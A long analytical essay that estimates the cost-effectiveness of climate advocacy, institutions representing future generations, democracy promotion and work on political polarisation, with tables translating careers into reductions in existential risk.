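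Advocacy is also scarce where emissions are growing. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the UN summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Yet Menon and Dooley report that over 70 per cent of the foundation money earmarked for a single country or region goes to the United States and Europe, partly because funders know few organisations elsewhere and doubt how much money those could absorb. A person with the right language and contacts, such as an Indonesian energy lawyer, could therefore be far more useful than the average recruit.

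There is reasonable evidence that the policies themselves work. An analysis of more than 220 evaluations found that policies for the power sector cut its emissions by an average of 9 per cent, and carbon taxes and trading schemes cut emissions by 5 to 13 per cent. These figures measure what policies achieve after adoption, so they do not show how much a campaign helps to get one adopted.

### What a dollar of advocacy buys

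In 2018 Founders Pledge estimated that donations to the Coalition for Rainforest Nations would avert a tonne of emissions for $0.12, with a plausible range of $0.02 to $0.72. The coalition helps countries with tropical forests to negotiate international payments for protecting them. In simplified form, an estimate of this kind is

cost per tonne = cost of campaign ÷ (tonnes averted if it succeeds × rise in the chance of success)

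A hypothetical example shows how such a low figure can arise. Suppose a $3 million campaign promotes a forest agreement that would avert 500 million tonnes of emissions. If the campaign raises the chance of agreement by 5 percentage points, it averts 25 million tonnes in expectation, at a cost of $0.12 per tonne. The cost would be $0.02 per tonne if the campaign raised the chance by 30 points, and $0.75 if it raised the chance by only 0.8 points.

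The assumed rise in the chance of success therefore matters most, because plausible values for it can produce the whole published range. Other doubts have smaller effects. If half the loggers moved to another forest, for instance, the cost would double to $0.24. The rise in the chance of success is also the hardest input to check, since a negotiation happens only once. Evaluators tend to study groups with a record of success, some of which were merely lucky, so $1 a tonne seems a safer guess for good advocacy in general.

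At about $1 per tonne of carbon dioxide averted, climate advocacy may compare well with global health work. Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100, which implies a cost of about $4,400 per life saved, roughly the same as for bednets. However, his estimate assumes about 4°C of warming by 2100. Less warming now looks likely, so each tonne probably does less harm than he estimated.

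The effect on temperature is small. The UN report estimates that 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide add about 0.1°C to peak warming, so $200 million of advocacy that averts emissions at $1 a tonne would prevent about 0.0001°C of warming.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Several rich countries have recently weakened their climate policies. In April 2025 Canada ended its carbon tax on consumers. In July the US Congress cut short tax credits for wind and solar power that it had expanded less than three years earlier. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and a month later its Environmental Protection Agency revoked the finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for federal limits on emissions. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, partly because power companies burned more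 coal.

These losses have changed the global warming forecast surprisingly little. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing American targets from its projections adds 0.06–0.07°C, and it attributes most of the latest rise in its forecast of warming under current policies to better data. Overall climate action has stalled for five years because progress in some countries has roughly cancelled out setbacks in others. By contrast, governments' commitments lowered projected warming by nearly 1°C in the five years after the 2015 Paris Agreement, according to La Opinión's *Cinco años sin avances*.

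The reversals leave more work to do and fewer people doing it, which raises the value of an extra recruit, but they also make success less likely. Suppose a third of the people working on American federal climate policy left and the chance of passing any given measure halved. If returns to additional people are logarithmic, the smaller workforce would make an extra recruit 1.5 times as valuable, but the lower chance of success would halve that, to three-quarters of the original value. State governments and other countries may offer better prospects until a president more supportive of climate policy takes office.

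Funding gaps can also open suddenly. Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) reports that a $3.5 million grant became the main funding for a new innovation initiative when Breakthrough Energy, Bill Gates's climate organisation, closed its climate programme in March 2025. Poor countries face a larger gap because total development aid fell by 23.3 per cent in 2025, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026).

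The reversals also strengthen the case for innovation policy. A legislature can abolish a carbon tax or a subsidy in a single vote, but if a subsidy has already lowered the cost of producing a technology such as batteries, much of its benefit will survive repeal.

### Inputs for the yardstick

In the central column, doubling the workforce for a decade would cost $200 billion. At $1 a tonne, that would avert 200 billion tonnes, or about 0.1°C of the 1.3°C of warming still expected this century. This is 8 per cent of the remaining warming, which the table rounds up to 10 per cent of the risk because the danger probably rises faster than the temperature.

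| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from climate change this century, including through conflict | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.5% | Central figure matches Ord's; the others are judgements |
| Average policy workforce over the decade | 300,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 | Judgement |
| Cost of averting a tonne | $10 | $1 | $0.12 | High column uses the 2018 estimate; the others are judgements |
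| Share of the risk removed by doubling that workforce for a decade | 2% | 10% | 20% | Calculated from the cost per tonne, then rounded |
| Cut in existential risk from 1,000 extra years of work | 0.00000001 points | 0.00001 points | 0.0005 points | Calculated |
| Tonnes averted for each life saved by 2100 | 20,000 | 9,000 | 4,400 | High column uses Bressler's estimate; the others are judgements |
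| Expected lives saved by the same work | 1,000 | 22,000 | 380,000 | Calculated |

Under the central estimates, each of the 25 careers lowers existential risk by about one chance in 170 million. The high column relies on the very generous assumption that an entire field could avert emissions as cheaply as one carefully chosen charity. If a specialist found work that cost-effective and the other central assumptions held, the result would be about eight times the central estimate, or a reduction of roughly 0.0001 percentage points per 1,000 years of work.

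## Appraising institution design

While AI governance, nuclear policy and climate policy each focus on a particular danger, institution design focuses on the governments that have to deal with all of them. People who work on it want governments to give more weight to people who are not yet born, for example by appointing an official to speak for them. They also want governments to make better decisions about everything, through more accurate forecasts or a more capable civil service. These aims are separate, since a finance ministry could become much better at forecasting next year's deficit and still ignore everything beyond the next election.

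### Four proposals for representing the future

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill trace political short-termism to three kinds of cause. Politicians know little about the distant effects of their decisions. They also care more about themselves and the people around them than about strangers born centuries from now. Even those with enough knowledge and goodwill face an election every few years, use budget estimates that rarely extend more than a decade ahead, and cannot bind their successors.

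Two of the proposed remedies would mainly improve information. A research institute inside government would choose its own topics and report on long-term trends, perhaps with a right to a reply from the legislature. A posterity impact statement would describe how a bill affects future people, much as an environmental impact assessment describes what a dam would do to a river. A British bill of 2020 would have made public bodies look at least 25 years ahead, but John and MacAskill would set no limit. They also suggest that legislators could pay an insurance premium against the long-term damage their bills are likely to cause. Nobody can say what a pension reform will do in 2300, however, so officials might fill in the impact statement as a formality.

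The third proposal is a futures assembly of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would serve for about two years and advise the government on behalf of future generations. No government has tried this. The nearest precedent is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016, which led to the referendum that ended the country's constitutional ban on abortion. This shows that politicians can act on an assembly's advice, but abortion matters to living voters, who could have punished them for ignoring it. Future generations can't punish politicians who ignore a futures assembly.

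The most radical idea is an upper house devoted to future generations, with the power to block any bill. Its members' pensions would depend on how well things had gone some decades later, possibly as judged by the house's members at that time. Each house would therefore have a reason to please the next. This works only if every house expects its successors to care about the distant future. Interest groups would also try to shape the house's targets, since housebuilders and conservation charities can both claim to speak for people not yet born. John and MacAskill call this proposal speculative and recommend starting with the milder ones.

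### Wales after ten years

Wales has put the first aim into law. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to pursue seven goals, including a healthier and more prosperous Wales, without compromising the needs of future generations. A Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies. The commissioner's strongest power is to investigate a public body through a section 20 review. The body must supply evidence and respond to the recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them.

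In *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, found good practice in places but no system-wide change. Campaigners told the committee that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. Commissioners had carried out only two section 20 reviews, partly because reviews cost extra and ministers control the budget. The office receives about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. A third review, on energy, began in July 2026, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet*.

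The best-known decision that supporters credit to the Act is the 2019 cancellation of a £1.6 billion motorway around Newport, which would have crossed a protected wetland. In *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, Price quotes the present commissioner, Derek Walker, as saying that the Act helped to protect the habitat and spare future generations the cost. The first minister who cancelled the road, Mark Drakeford, gave two other reasons in *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport* (2019). His cabinet had decided it could not afford the road, and he would have refused it anyway because he gave more weight to the environmental damage than the planning inspector had. Near the end of his letter, he mentions the Act in a list of legal duties and concludes only that cancelling the road would not breach it. The Act may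 have influenced how he weighed the damage, but nothing in the letter suggests it was decisive.

The cancellation may not last either. In October 2026 ministers ordered an 18-month study of new road options, according to the Welsh Government's *Plans for third Menai crossing and roads-based solution for M4 around Newport*. Later that month the Senedd voted for a relief road, on a motion from the party that had cancelled the first one. Groves reports in *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans* that the party's leader attributed the 2019 decision mainly to cost. If the Act raised the chance of cancellation by 10 percentage points, and a new road opens 15 years later than the old one would have, the Act accounts for an expected delay of a year and a half. It is also unclear whether the delay helps future people, since the inspector had concluded after an 83-day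 inquiry that the road should go ahead.

The Act's influence is easier to see in smaller decisions. Price's *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* reports that a seaweed farm used the Act to win an appeal against a short-term licence, and that Walker persuaded the government to tackle pollution in all rivers, not just protected ones. He has had less success so far with a larger industry. In November 2026 he asked ministers to stop approving AI data centres until they had issued national guidance, according to Price's *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. On 2 December a minister announced talks with an investor about building another at a former coal mine, according to Shipton's *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*.

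### Whether powerful bodies survive

Stronger versions of such bodies have not lasted long, which complicates the obvious remedy of giving them more power. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a Commissioner for Future Generations who could demand information from ministries and delay bills. Parliament appointed no successor when the first term ended in 2006, and two academics told the Senedd committee that the office's powers had led to its abolition. In 2008 Hungary's parliament elected a similar commissioner, who could investigate environmental complaints and challenge official decisions in court. In 2012 a new constitution reduced the post to a deputy in a general ombudsman's office, with weaker powers. Neither office lasted long enough for anyone to measure its effect on the long-term future.

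John and MacAskill conclude that bodies with decisive powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government. Two cases are weak evidence for this, and the Hungarian one is ambiguous because the new constitution merged other specialist ombudsmen into the same office. Bodies without such powers don't always last either. The US Office of Technology Assessment could only advise Congress, which closed it in 1995 after 23 years.

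Finland's Committee for the Future, made up of 17 members of parliament, has lasted since 1993 with little formal power. It rarely handles bills, but once each parliamentary term it drafts parliament's reply to a government report on a long-term issue. It has probably survived because it threatens no minister and its members belong to the parties that would have to vote to abolish it. Its influence is hard to trace because members may take what they learn there into debates on ordinary laws. Walker wants the Senedd to set up a similar committee, according to Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*.

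A powerful body can be valuable despite a short life. An office that improves ten decisions a year for five years achieves more than one that improves one a year for thirty years. If the greatest dangers come soon, the powerful office could be the better choice even if a later government is sure to close it.

### Forecasts and a more capable civil service

The second aim has produced better experiments. From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence services' research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast political events. It identified the first superforecasters. In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues reported that less than an hour of training made volunteers' forecasts 6 to 11 per cent more accurate, on a score that penalises confident errors.

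Governments have found it harder to use such forecasts. The American intelligence services ran a prediction market in which officials with security clearances traded on their forecasts of world events, but closed it in 2020 after ten years. Governments may also have greater needs than accuracy. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked about 1,500 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very accurate and, if anything, too cautious. If that is typical, leaders would gain more from acting on the forecasts they already receive than from more accurate ones. Nobody has shown that training forecasters improves a government's decisions.

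Research for legislators has a somewhat stronger record. John and MacAskill cite a survey in which 91 per cent of congressional staff rated the Office of Technology Assessment's reports as useful or very useful. According to an analysis they also cite, the office's studies of synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. Falling oil prices gave Congress another strong reason to abandon synthetic fuels, but if the studies deserved even 1 per cent of the credit, they saved $600 million, about thirty times the office's annual cost.

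Good evidence on the civil service as a whole comes from a 2018 study by Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger of about 4,700 public projects in Nigeria, such as wells and schools. An increase of one standard deviation in the autonomy managers gave officials was associated with completion rates about 18 per cent higher. More monitoring and incentive pay were associated with lower completion rates. These are correlations, and they may not apply to preventing a catastrophe that has never happened, which is very different from drilling a well.

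A government can find out within a few years whether a change in management gets more wells finished, and correct its mistakes, but it can't find out whether a futures assembly has helped the people of 2300. A reformer who doubts that anyone can judge distant effects therefore has a reason to work on general competence instead, and rely on later governments to use it well.

### Why general improvements are hard to rank

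The long-term value of a better civil service depends on the problems its officials go on to address. 80,000 Hours removed institutional decision-making from its list of pressing problems in June 2025, along with other work that helps people solve problems in general. It had always found such work hard to rank against the problems the work is meant to help solve, and the overlap made the list confusing. It still considers the work very valuable.

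Watney suggests why one reform could help with many dangers. The abilities that let officials respond quickly to a new cyber or biological threat are much the same ones that let them approve AI-designed drugs faster, so a government that is good at one is likely to be good at the other. An assessor can represent this by assuming that a reform removes the same small share, g, of every risk. Reforms take time, so only the risk still ahead when they take effect counts:

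cut in risk = g × sum of (risk this century × share still ahead)

The table assumes that a reform takes about ten years to have an effect and then removes 1 per cent of each remaining risk. The first three risk figures are the central estimates from earlier sections. The figure for engineered pandemics is a judgement between the superforecasters' 0.01 per cent and Ord's 3.3 per cent, and the shares of risk still ahead are also judgements.

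| Danger | Existential risk this century | Share still ahead | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 50% | 0.015 points |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.2% | 80% | 0.0016 points |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 90% | 0.0009 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.2% | 80% | 0.0016 points |
| Total | 3.5% | 55% | 0.019 points |

Almost four-fifths of the general reform's benefit comes from reducing AI risk, so its effect on the other three dangers adds little. A law that immediately removed 1 per cent of the AI risk would cut existential risk by 0.03 percentage points. To match it, the general reform would have to remove about 1.6 per cent of every remaining risk. But if the risk from AI is only 0.4 per cent, as the superforecasters' median implies, the other dangers would supply two-thirds of the benefit. General reform is therefore most attractive to someone who is unsure which danger is greatest.

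The weakest assumption is that the share g is the same for every danger. A reform of the American civil service has no direct effect on Chinese AI developers or Pakistani missile crews. Anyone assessing a specific reform should give each danger its own value of g, and set it to zero where the reformed government has no influence.

### Capable governments with bad aims

Competence helps a government do whatever its leaders want. A more efficient ministry could run a better vaccine programme or a better system of censorship, and a state with excellent foresight might use it to win an arms race. If a reform has an 80 per cent chance of serving good ends and a 20 per cent chance of serving bad ones, its expected value is zero when the harm in the bad case is four times the benefit in the good one. That ratio is plausible for reforms that would help a ruler seize power permanently.

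Giving more weight to future people is a partial answer, because it changes what governments aim at. But leaders could use the interests of future generations as an excuse to sacrifice people alive today or to entrench their own values. Reforms that expose mistakes, such as independent audits and published forecasts that anyone can check later, are safer because they make it harder for a government to hide failures, whatever its aims. The country also matters, since the same training is worth more in a ministry that answers to courts and voters.

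### Whether the reforms would come too late

Changing how a government thinks takes a long time. The Welsh ministers who created the Act planned a 20-year programme of cultural change, and its results at the halfway point are mixed. 80,000 Hours, however, thinks AI that can match people across most tasks could arrive by 2030. Watney notes that governments had about 25 years to build the institutions of the nuclear age, and doubts that they have even a decade for trial and error with AI.

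A delay reduces the benefit but does not eliminate it. If reforms took so long that only a tenth of the AI risk was still ahead, and the other shares stayed the same, the total risk reduction in the table would fall from 0.019 to 0.007 points. The loss is smaller if AI progress is slower than expected, or if the danger lasts for decades after powerful AI arrives.

Some reforms are also much faster than others. A legislature can open a small research office within a year or two, whereas a new upper house might need a constitutional amendment. Watney proposes building technical bodies outside government, which could absorb them later if needed. Watney also proposes setting up two or three organisations with the same mission but different approaches to speed up trial and error. Someone who expects powerful AI soon should favour this kind of work, which overlaps heavily with AI governance.

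### Inputs for the yardstick

The workforce below includes people who try to change how governments make decisions, but not the far larger number who audit or staff those governments. The benefits therefore also cover only what reformers could achieve. In the central column, a doubled workforce has a one-in-ten chance of securing a major reform in the most important governments. Such a reform removes a tenth of the remaining risk after allowing for repeal and misuse, so the expected reduction in that risk is 1 per cent.

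| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined existential risk from the four dangers this century | 0.5% | 3.5% | 14% | Sums of published forecasts and earlier judgements |
| Share of that risk still ahead when reforms take effect | 20% | 55% | 80% | Judgement |
| Average workforce over the decade | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | Judgement |
| Share of the remaining risk removed by doubling that workforce for a decade | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | Judgement |
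| Cut in existential risk from 1,000 extra years of work | 0.0000001 points | 0.0001 points | 0.016 points | Calculated |
| Equivalent gain from reforms that become locked in | 0 | 0.00002 points | 0.006 points | Calculated from judgements |

Under the central estimates, each of the 25 careers lowers existential risk by about one chance in 18 million. The low estimate could reasonably be negative, because a reform that strengthens the wrong government increases the risk.

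The last row covers the other route to long-term impact, in which institutions improve the future without preventing a catastrophe. The central figure combines a 5 per cent chance that political institutions become locked in this century, a 1 per cent chance that a doubled workforce would then have changed them for the better, and a 5 per cent increase in the value of the whole future if it had. Multiplying these gives an expected improvement of 0.0025 per cent from the doubling, and 1,000 years of work would deliver less than a hundredth of that. The high figure uses 20, 5 and 20 per cent for the same three values. No historical record supports any of these numbers. A reader who doubts lock-in can leave the row out, which reduces the central total by only about a ninth.

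## Appraising democracy promotion and the reduction of polarisation

Rules that make governments think ahead do little good if a ruler can ignore them or if hostile parties keep undoing each other's work. Democracy promotion addresses the first problem, and work on polarisation addresses the second. They need separate scores because a country can have one problem without the other. A one-party state may show no open hostility between parties, and a country whose voters detest each other can still hold fair elections.

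### What democracy does for the long term

Democracies have very rarely fought one another. Critics suspect a hidden cause, such as trade or the Cold War alliance that many democracies belonged to. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that such a cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to explain this pattern. The correlation is therefore unusually robust, though nobody can run an experiment to prove that democracy causes the peace.

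The finding does not cover the pairs of countries most relevant to nuclear war. A war between Russia and NATO or between China and the United States would involve an autocracy, and making a small country democratic changes neither relationship. Elections may also not be enough to prevent war. India and Pakistan both had elected governments and nuclear weapons when they fought over Kargil in 1999, but Pakistan's army appears to have planned the operation with little civilian control.

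Researchers have tried harder to establish cause and effect for economic growth. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) studied 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it between 1960 and 2010. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because dictatorships tend to fall during recessions. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore controlled for each country's past income, compared countries that democratised with others on a similar economic path, and used regional waves of democratisation to isolate changes that did not start with a country's own economy. Each method put the gain in income per person at roughly 20 to 25 per cent after 25 years. Acemoglu says in MIT News' *Democracy fosters economic growth* that the gain is hardly noticeable after five or six years.

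Later studies disagree about the size of the effect and even its direction. *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness* (Eberhardt, 2022) let the effect vary between countries and found an average gain of only 10 per cent. *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025) found that democracy has slowed growth this century, possibly because voters turned to populists who restricted trade. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) estimated that hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features, are about 20 per cent poorer than full democracies or full autocracies. If so, a campaign that moves an autocracy only partway to democracy could leave it poorer.

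All these studies aim to measure causal effects, but they have few cases. Doucette (2024), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, simulated the standard method on data for about 180 countries. The method reliably detects an effect only if democracy makes countries at least 16 per cent richer. When the true effect is small, the studies that detect it will exaggerate its size. A modest positive effect still seems more likely than none, but 20 per cent is probably too high.

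Even the full 20 per cent would matter little for the far future. At 2 per cent annual growth, that gain would put a country about nine years ahead. If the country has 1 per cent of the world's people, this is like bringing all human progress forward by a month. On Ord's figures for a million-year future, that would be worth about as much as raising humanity's chance of survival by one in 11 million.

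Democracy may also help societies to correct mistakes. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. In China's Great Leap Forward, officials hid failed harvests and tens of millions of people died. This correlation has a plausible mechanism, but the mechanism depends on voters seeing the harm in time to respond, so it would not work for a mistake that killed everyone. An earlier version of Narita's paper, *The Curse of Democracy* (2021), also found that democracy increased deaths from Covid-19 in 2020, although autocracies may have reported a smaller share of their deaths.

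The most direct link between this work and the far future is protection against a permanent dictatorship, which advanced AI might make possible. Historical data can't test this link, but they show how quickly ordinary regimes change. Campos and colleagues found that since 1960 democracies have lasted 23 years on average, autocracies 17 and hybrid regimes almost 15. If democracies and autocracies ended at the constant rates these averages imply, and each always gave way to the other, turning an autocracy into a democracy today would make the country 36 percentage points more likely to be democratic in ten years, but only 8 points more likely in 25. In practice the effect would last longer, because one dictatorship often replaces another.

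If political arrangements might become permanent at some date, it matters most which countries are democratic just before then. This favours defending democracy in the few countries that lead in AI over spreading it elsewhere.

### The decline of democracy

The global trend is away from democracy. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to score countries on hundreds of features of democracy. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Democracy was declining in 44 countries and advancing in 18, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005.

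The size of the decline depends on the average used. If every country counts equally, democracy is back to its 1995 level, 10 per cent below its peak. Weighted by population, the average is back to its 1978 level and 30 per cent below its peak, mainly because of changes in a few very populous countries such as India. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that experts may just have become more pessimistic, since more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little global decline. V-Dem's defenders reply that such measures can miss how modern autocrats weaken courts and newspapers while still holding elections.

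The United States lost its V-Dem status as a liberal democracy in 2025. Its score fell by 24 per cent and its rank from 20th to 51st, according to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year*. Nord and colleagues attribute this largely to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency, while Congress's ability to check it fell by a third. President Trump's supporters see this as an elected president taking control of an unelected bureaucracy. Both accounts are compatible with V-Dem's finding that the electoral parts of American democracy remain stable for now.

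### Whether outside help works

The best-known study of democracy aid is *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2003* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and Seligson, 2007). It covers 165 countries and separates USAID's democracy programmes from other aid. An extra $10 million of democracy aid was associated with a rise of about a quarter of a point on a 13-point scale of political freedom. This was a large effect for the money, since the average country improved by only 0.04 points a year, but the average country received just $2.3 million a year.

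USAID might have picked countries that were already becoming freer. To check, Finkel and colleagues compared each country with its own record. They also predicted aid from other factors, including how often the *New York Times* mentioned senior State Department officials in connection with a country. The estimated effect of aid fell by at most about a third. The second check is weak because senior officials who take an interest in a country usually bring diplomatic pressure as well as money, and the pressure could have caused the gains in democracy.

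Aid for elections, for civil society and for the media was in each case associated with progress in that area. Aid for human rights was associated with worse human rights, perhaps because USAID sent it where abuses were growing, or because the groups it funded exposed more abuses. The team later added data for 2004, when Iraq alone received 31 per cent of the democracy aid, and still found a benefit, according to Vanderbilt University's *U.S. assistance for democracy building still working* (2007).

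The effect then shrank sharply. *Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues, 2018), an update for USAID, estimated that $10 million in aid added about 7 points on V-Dem's 100-point scale of electoral democracy between 1992 and 2000, but only 0.3 between 2001 and 2014. A change in the spending records may explain part of the drop. Returns also diminished as aid increased, with the effect close to zero once a country received $200–300 million a year. Even without diminishing returns, $200 million would add only about 6 points at the later rate, too little to turn a firm autocracy into a democracy.

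Other researchers question whether the aid caused the progress. Steele, Pemstein and Meserve (2020), in *Democracy Promotion and Electoral Quality*, reproduced the link between aid and overall democracy, but found no consistent improvement in the things the aid was meant to fix, such as voter registers and election commissions. They suspect that donors often reward countries that are already democratising. Niño-Zarazúa, Horigoshi and Gisselquist (2022), in *Aid's impact on democracy*, are more positive. They found a small benefit across 148 countries from 1995 to 2018, and the benefit was larger where democracy was already advancing than where it was declining. Gisselquist, Niño-Zarazúa and Samarin (2021), in their systematic review *Does aid support democracy?*, also concluded that democracy aid generally helps more than it hinders.

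These studies support a small average benefit, but they don't reliably show which programmes to fund. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues found the strongest effects for civil society, free media and human rights. In the 2018 update, aid for good governance had the best results, and aid for political competition was sometimes associated with worse results.

Field experiments provide clearer evidence on election monitoring. In Armenia's 2003 presidential election, observers received lists of polling stations chosen almost at random. Susan Hyde found that the incumbent's first-round vote share was about 6 percentage points lower at the stations they visited. In Afghanistan in 2010, Michael Callen and James Long told officials at randomly chosen polling centres that someone would photograph the posted results and compare them with the final count. Theft of election materials fell by about 60 per cent,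 and votes for candidates connected to election officials fell by about 25 per cent.

But cheats can adapt. In Ghana in 2008, Nahomi Ichino and Matthias Schündeln found that observers reduced suspicious voter registrations, but some of these moved to nearby places without observers. Observers also arrive too late to help a candidate the government has already jailed.

### Funding cuts, backlash and charges of interference

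American democracy aid grew from $121 million a year in 1990 to $722 million in 2003, in constant dollars, according to *Sponsoring Democracy*. By the early 2020s it had reached roughly $3 billion. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the cancellation of 83 per cent of USAID's programmes, and the State Department absorbed the rest in July. The administration also withheld money from the National Endowment for Democracy, which supports parties, unions and independent media abroad, and the endowment sued to recover it. That July the State Department told embassies to stop commenting on the fairness of most foreign elections.

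Supporters of the cuts said the programmes promoted progressive causes and meddled in other countries' politics. Opponents said the cuts abandoned dissidents and pleased autocrats. The charge of meddling has some historical basis. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 81 attempts by the United States, and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia, to help one side in a foreign election between 1946 and 2000. Governments cite such cases when they restrict foreign funding, though many also want to silence their critics. Between 1993 and 2012, 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries passed such restrictions. An outsider who trains poll workers for every party is therefore safer from backlash than one who helps a favoured candidate.

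The cuts make a remaining specialist or donor more valuable, but aid seems to achieve least where democracy is declining, as it now is in 44 countries. Autocracies that have started to democratise look more promising, because Nord and colleagues report that 70 per cent of them succeed. But at that rate, most would probably succeed without one more donor, so the best targets are those whose success is in doubt.

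### Dislike, disagreement and support for undemocratic acts

People use "polarisation" to mean several things. One is dislike of the other party, which political scientists usually measure by asking people to rate that party from 0 to 100. Americans' average rating of the other party fell from about 48 in the late 1970s to about 20 in 2020. Disagreement on policy is separate, since two people can want the same tax rate and still despise each other's parties. Support for undemocratic acts, such as ignoring a court ruling that hurts one's own side, is also separate.

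The Strengthening Democracy Challenge tested whether short online treatments could change these attitudes. Jan Voelkel, Robb Willer and colleagues chose 25 treatments from 252 proposals, tested them on more than 32,000 Americans and published the results in 2024. Twenty-three reduced dislike of the other party, and stories about likeable people with opposing views worked especially well. Only six reduced support for undemocratic acts. The most successful of these corrected people's exaggerated beliefs about how many of their opponents would break democratic rules, or showed them what had happened in countries where democracy collapsed.

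The effects faded quickly. When the team surveyed participants again about two weeks later, some effects on dislike were still measurable but smaller. In 2025 Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood combined the results of earlier studies and found that 77 treatments had improved ratings of the other party by an average of 5.4 points. In their new experiments, repeating treatments or combining several did little to make the effect larger or longer-lasting. A programme based on such treatments would need to reach people repeatedly, and even that might not work.

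Reducing dislike between parties may not protect democracy. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood had people play a game in which a partner from the other party was generous or selfish with money. The game changed how much people disliked that party by about as much as American opinion had changed over decades. Yet it had no detectable effect on their support for democratic norms or their willingness to punish their own party's politicians for poor performance. This is causal evidence against the common assumption in the field that reducing dislike protects democracy, though survey answers may not predict what people would do in a real crisis.

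Policy disagreement may be a greater danger to democracy than hostility between voters, because it gives voters a reason to forgive undemocratic behaviour by their own side. In a 2020 study, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between invented candidates. Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost only about a tenth of their support, and voters with strong policy views were the least willing to switch. Someone who wants to protect elections should therefore work on courts, election offices and politicians' incentives before trying to reduce hostility between voters.

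### Changing social media feeds

Experiments on social media have also given mixed results. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. This greatly changed what people saw but did not significantly affect their dislike of the other party.

A more targeted change did have an effect. For a 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts on X expressing hostility towards opponents or support for undemocratic acts. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, it moved such posts up or down the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers. Seeing fewer of these posts improved volunteers' ratings of the other party by about 2 points, and seeing more worsened them by about as much. The team compared the size of this effect to three years of the national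 trend, but did not establish whether the effect lasted.

A feed can also change people's opinions without changing how much they dislike the other party. In a study published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed made people's views on some current issues more conservative, but had no significant effect on hostility between parties.

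Anyone who controls a social media feed could use it to favour one political side. Conservatives accused Twitter's former managers of doing this, and progressives now accuse Elon Musk of it. A rule that ranks "hostile" posts lower would need a published definition of hostility and independent checks that it treats similar posts from each party alike.

Partisans have argued over foreign interference in a similar way. A Republican-led Senate committee confirmed that Russia ran a campaign to influence the 2016 election, contrary to claims that the story was a hoax. But Gregory Eady and colleagues found in 2023 that 1 per cent of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 70 per cent of exposure to Russian accounts, and that exposure had no measurable link to changes in attitudes or voting. Their study did not cover the emails that Russian hackers stole and released, which may have mattered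 more.

### Polarisation as a risk factor

Hostility between parties could increase existential risk by blocking treaties and safety laws. The US Senate needs two-thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty, so the president almost always needs votes from the other party. In 1988 the Senate approved a treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles by 93 votes to 5. It rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, largely along party lines, and approved New START, a nuclear arms reduction treaty, in 2010 by only 71 to 26. The treaties differed in content, so we cannot isolate the effect of polarisation from these votes.

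Presidents can make international agreements without the Senate's approval, but those agreements are easier to undo. President Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump withdrew the United States from it three years later. Polarisation may therefore reduce both the number of agreements and how long they last.

James Curry and Frances Lee found that most important American laws still pass with votes from both parties, much as they did in the 1970s. Some AI policies have also drawn support from both parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Two months earlier, Congress had passed a law against intimate deepfakes almost unanimously. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed compulsory government testing of the most advanced AI systems.

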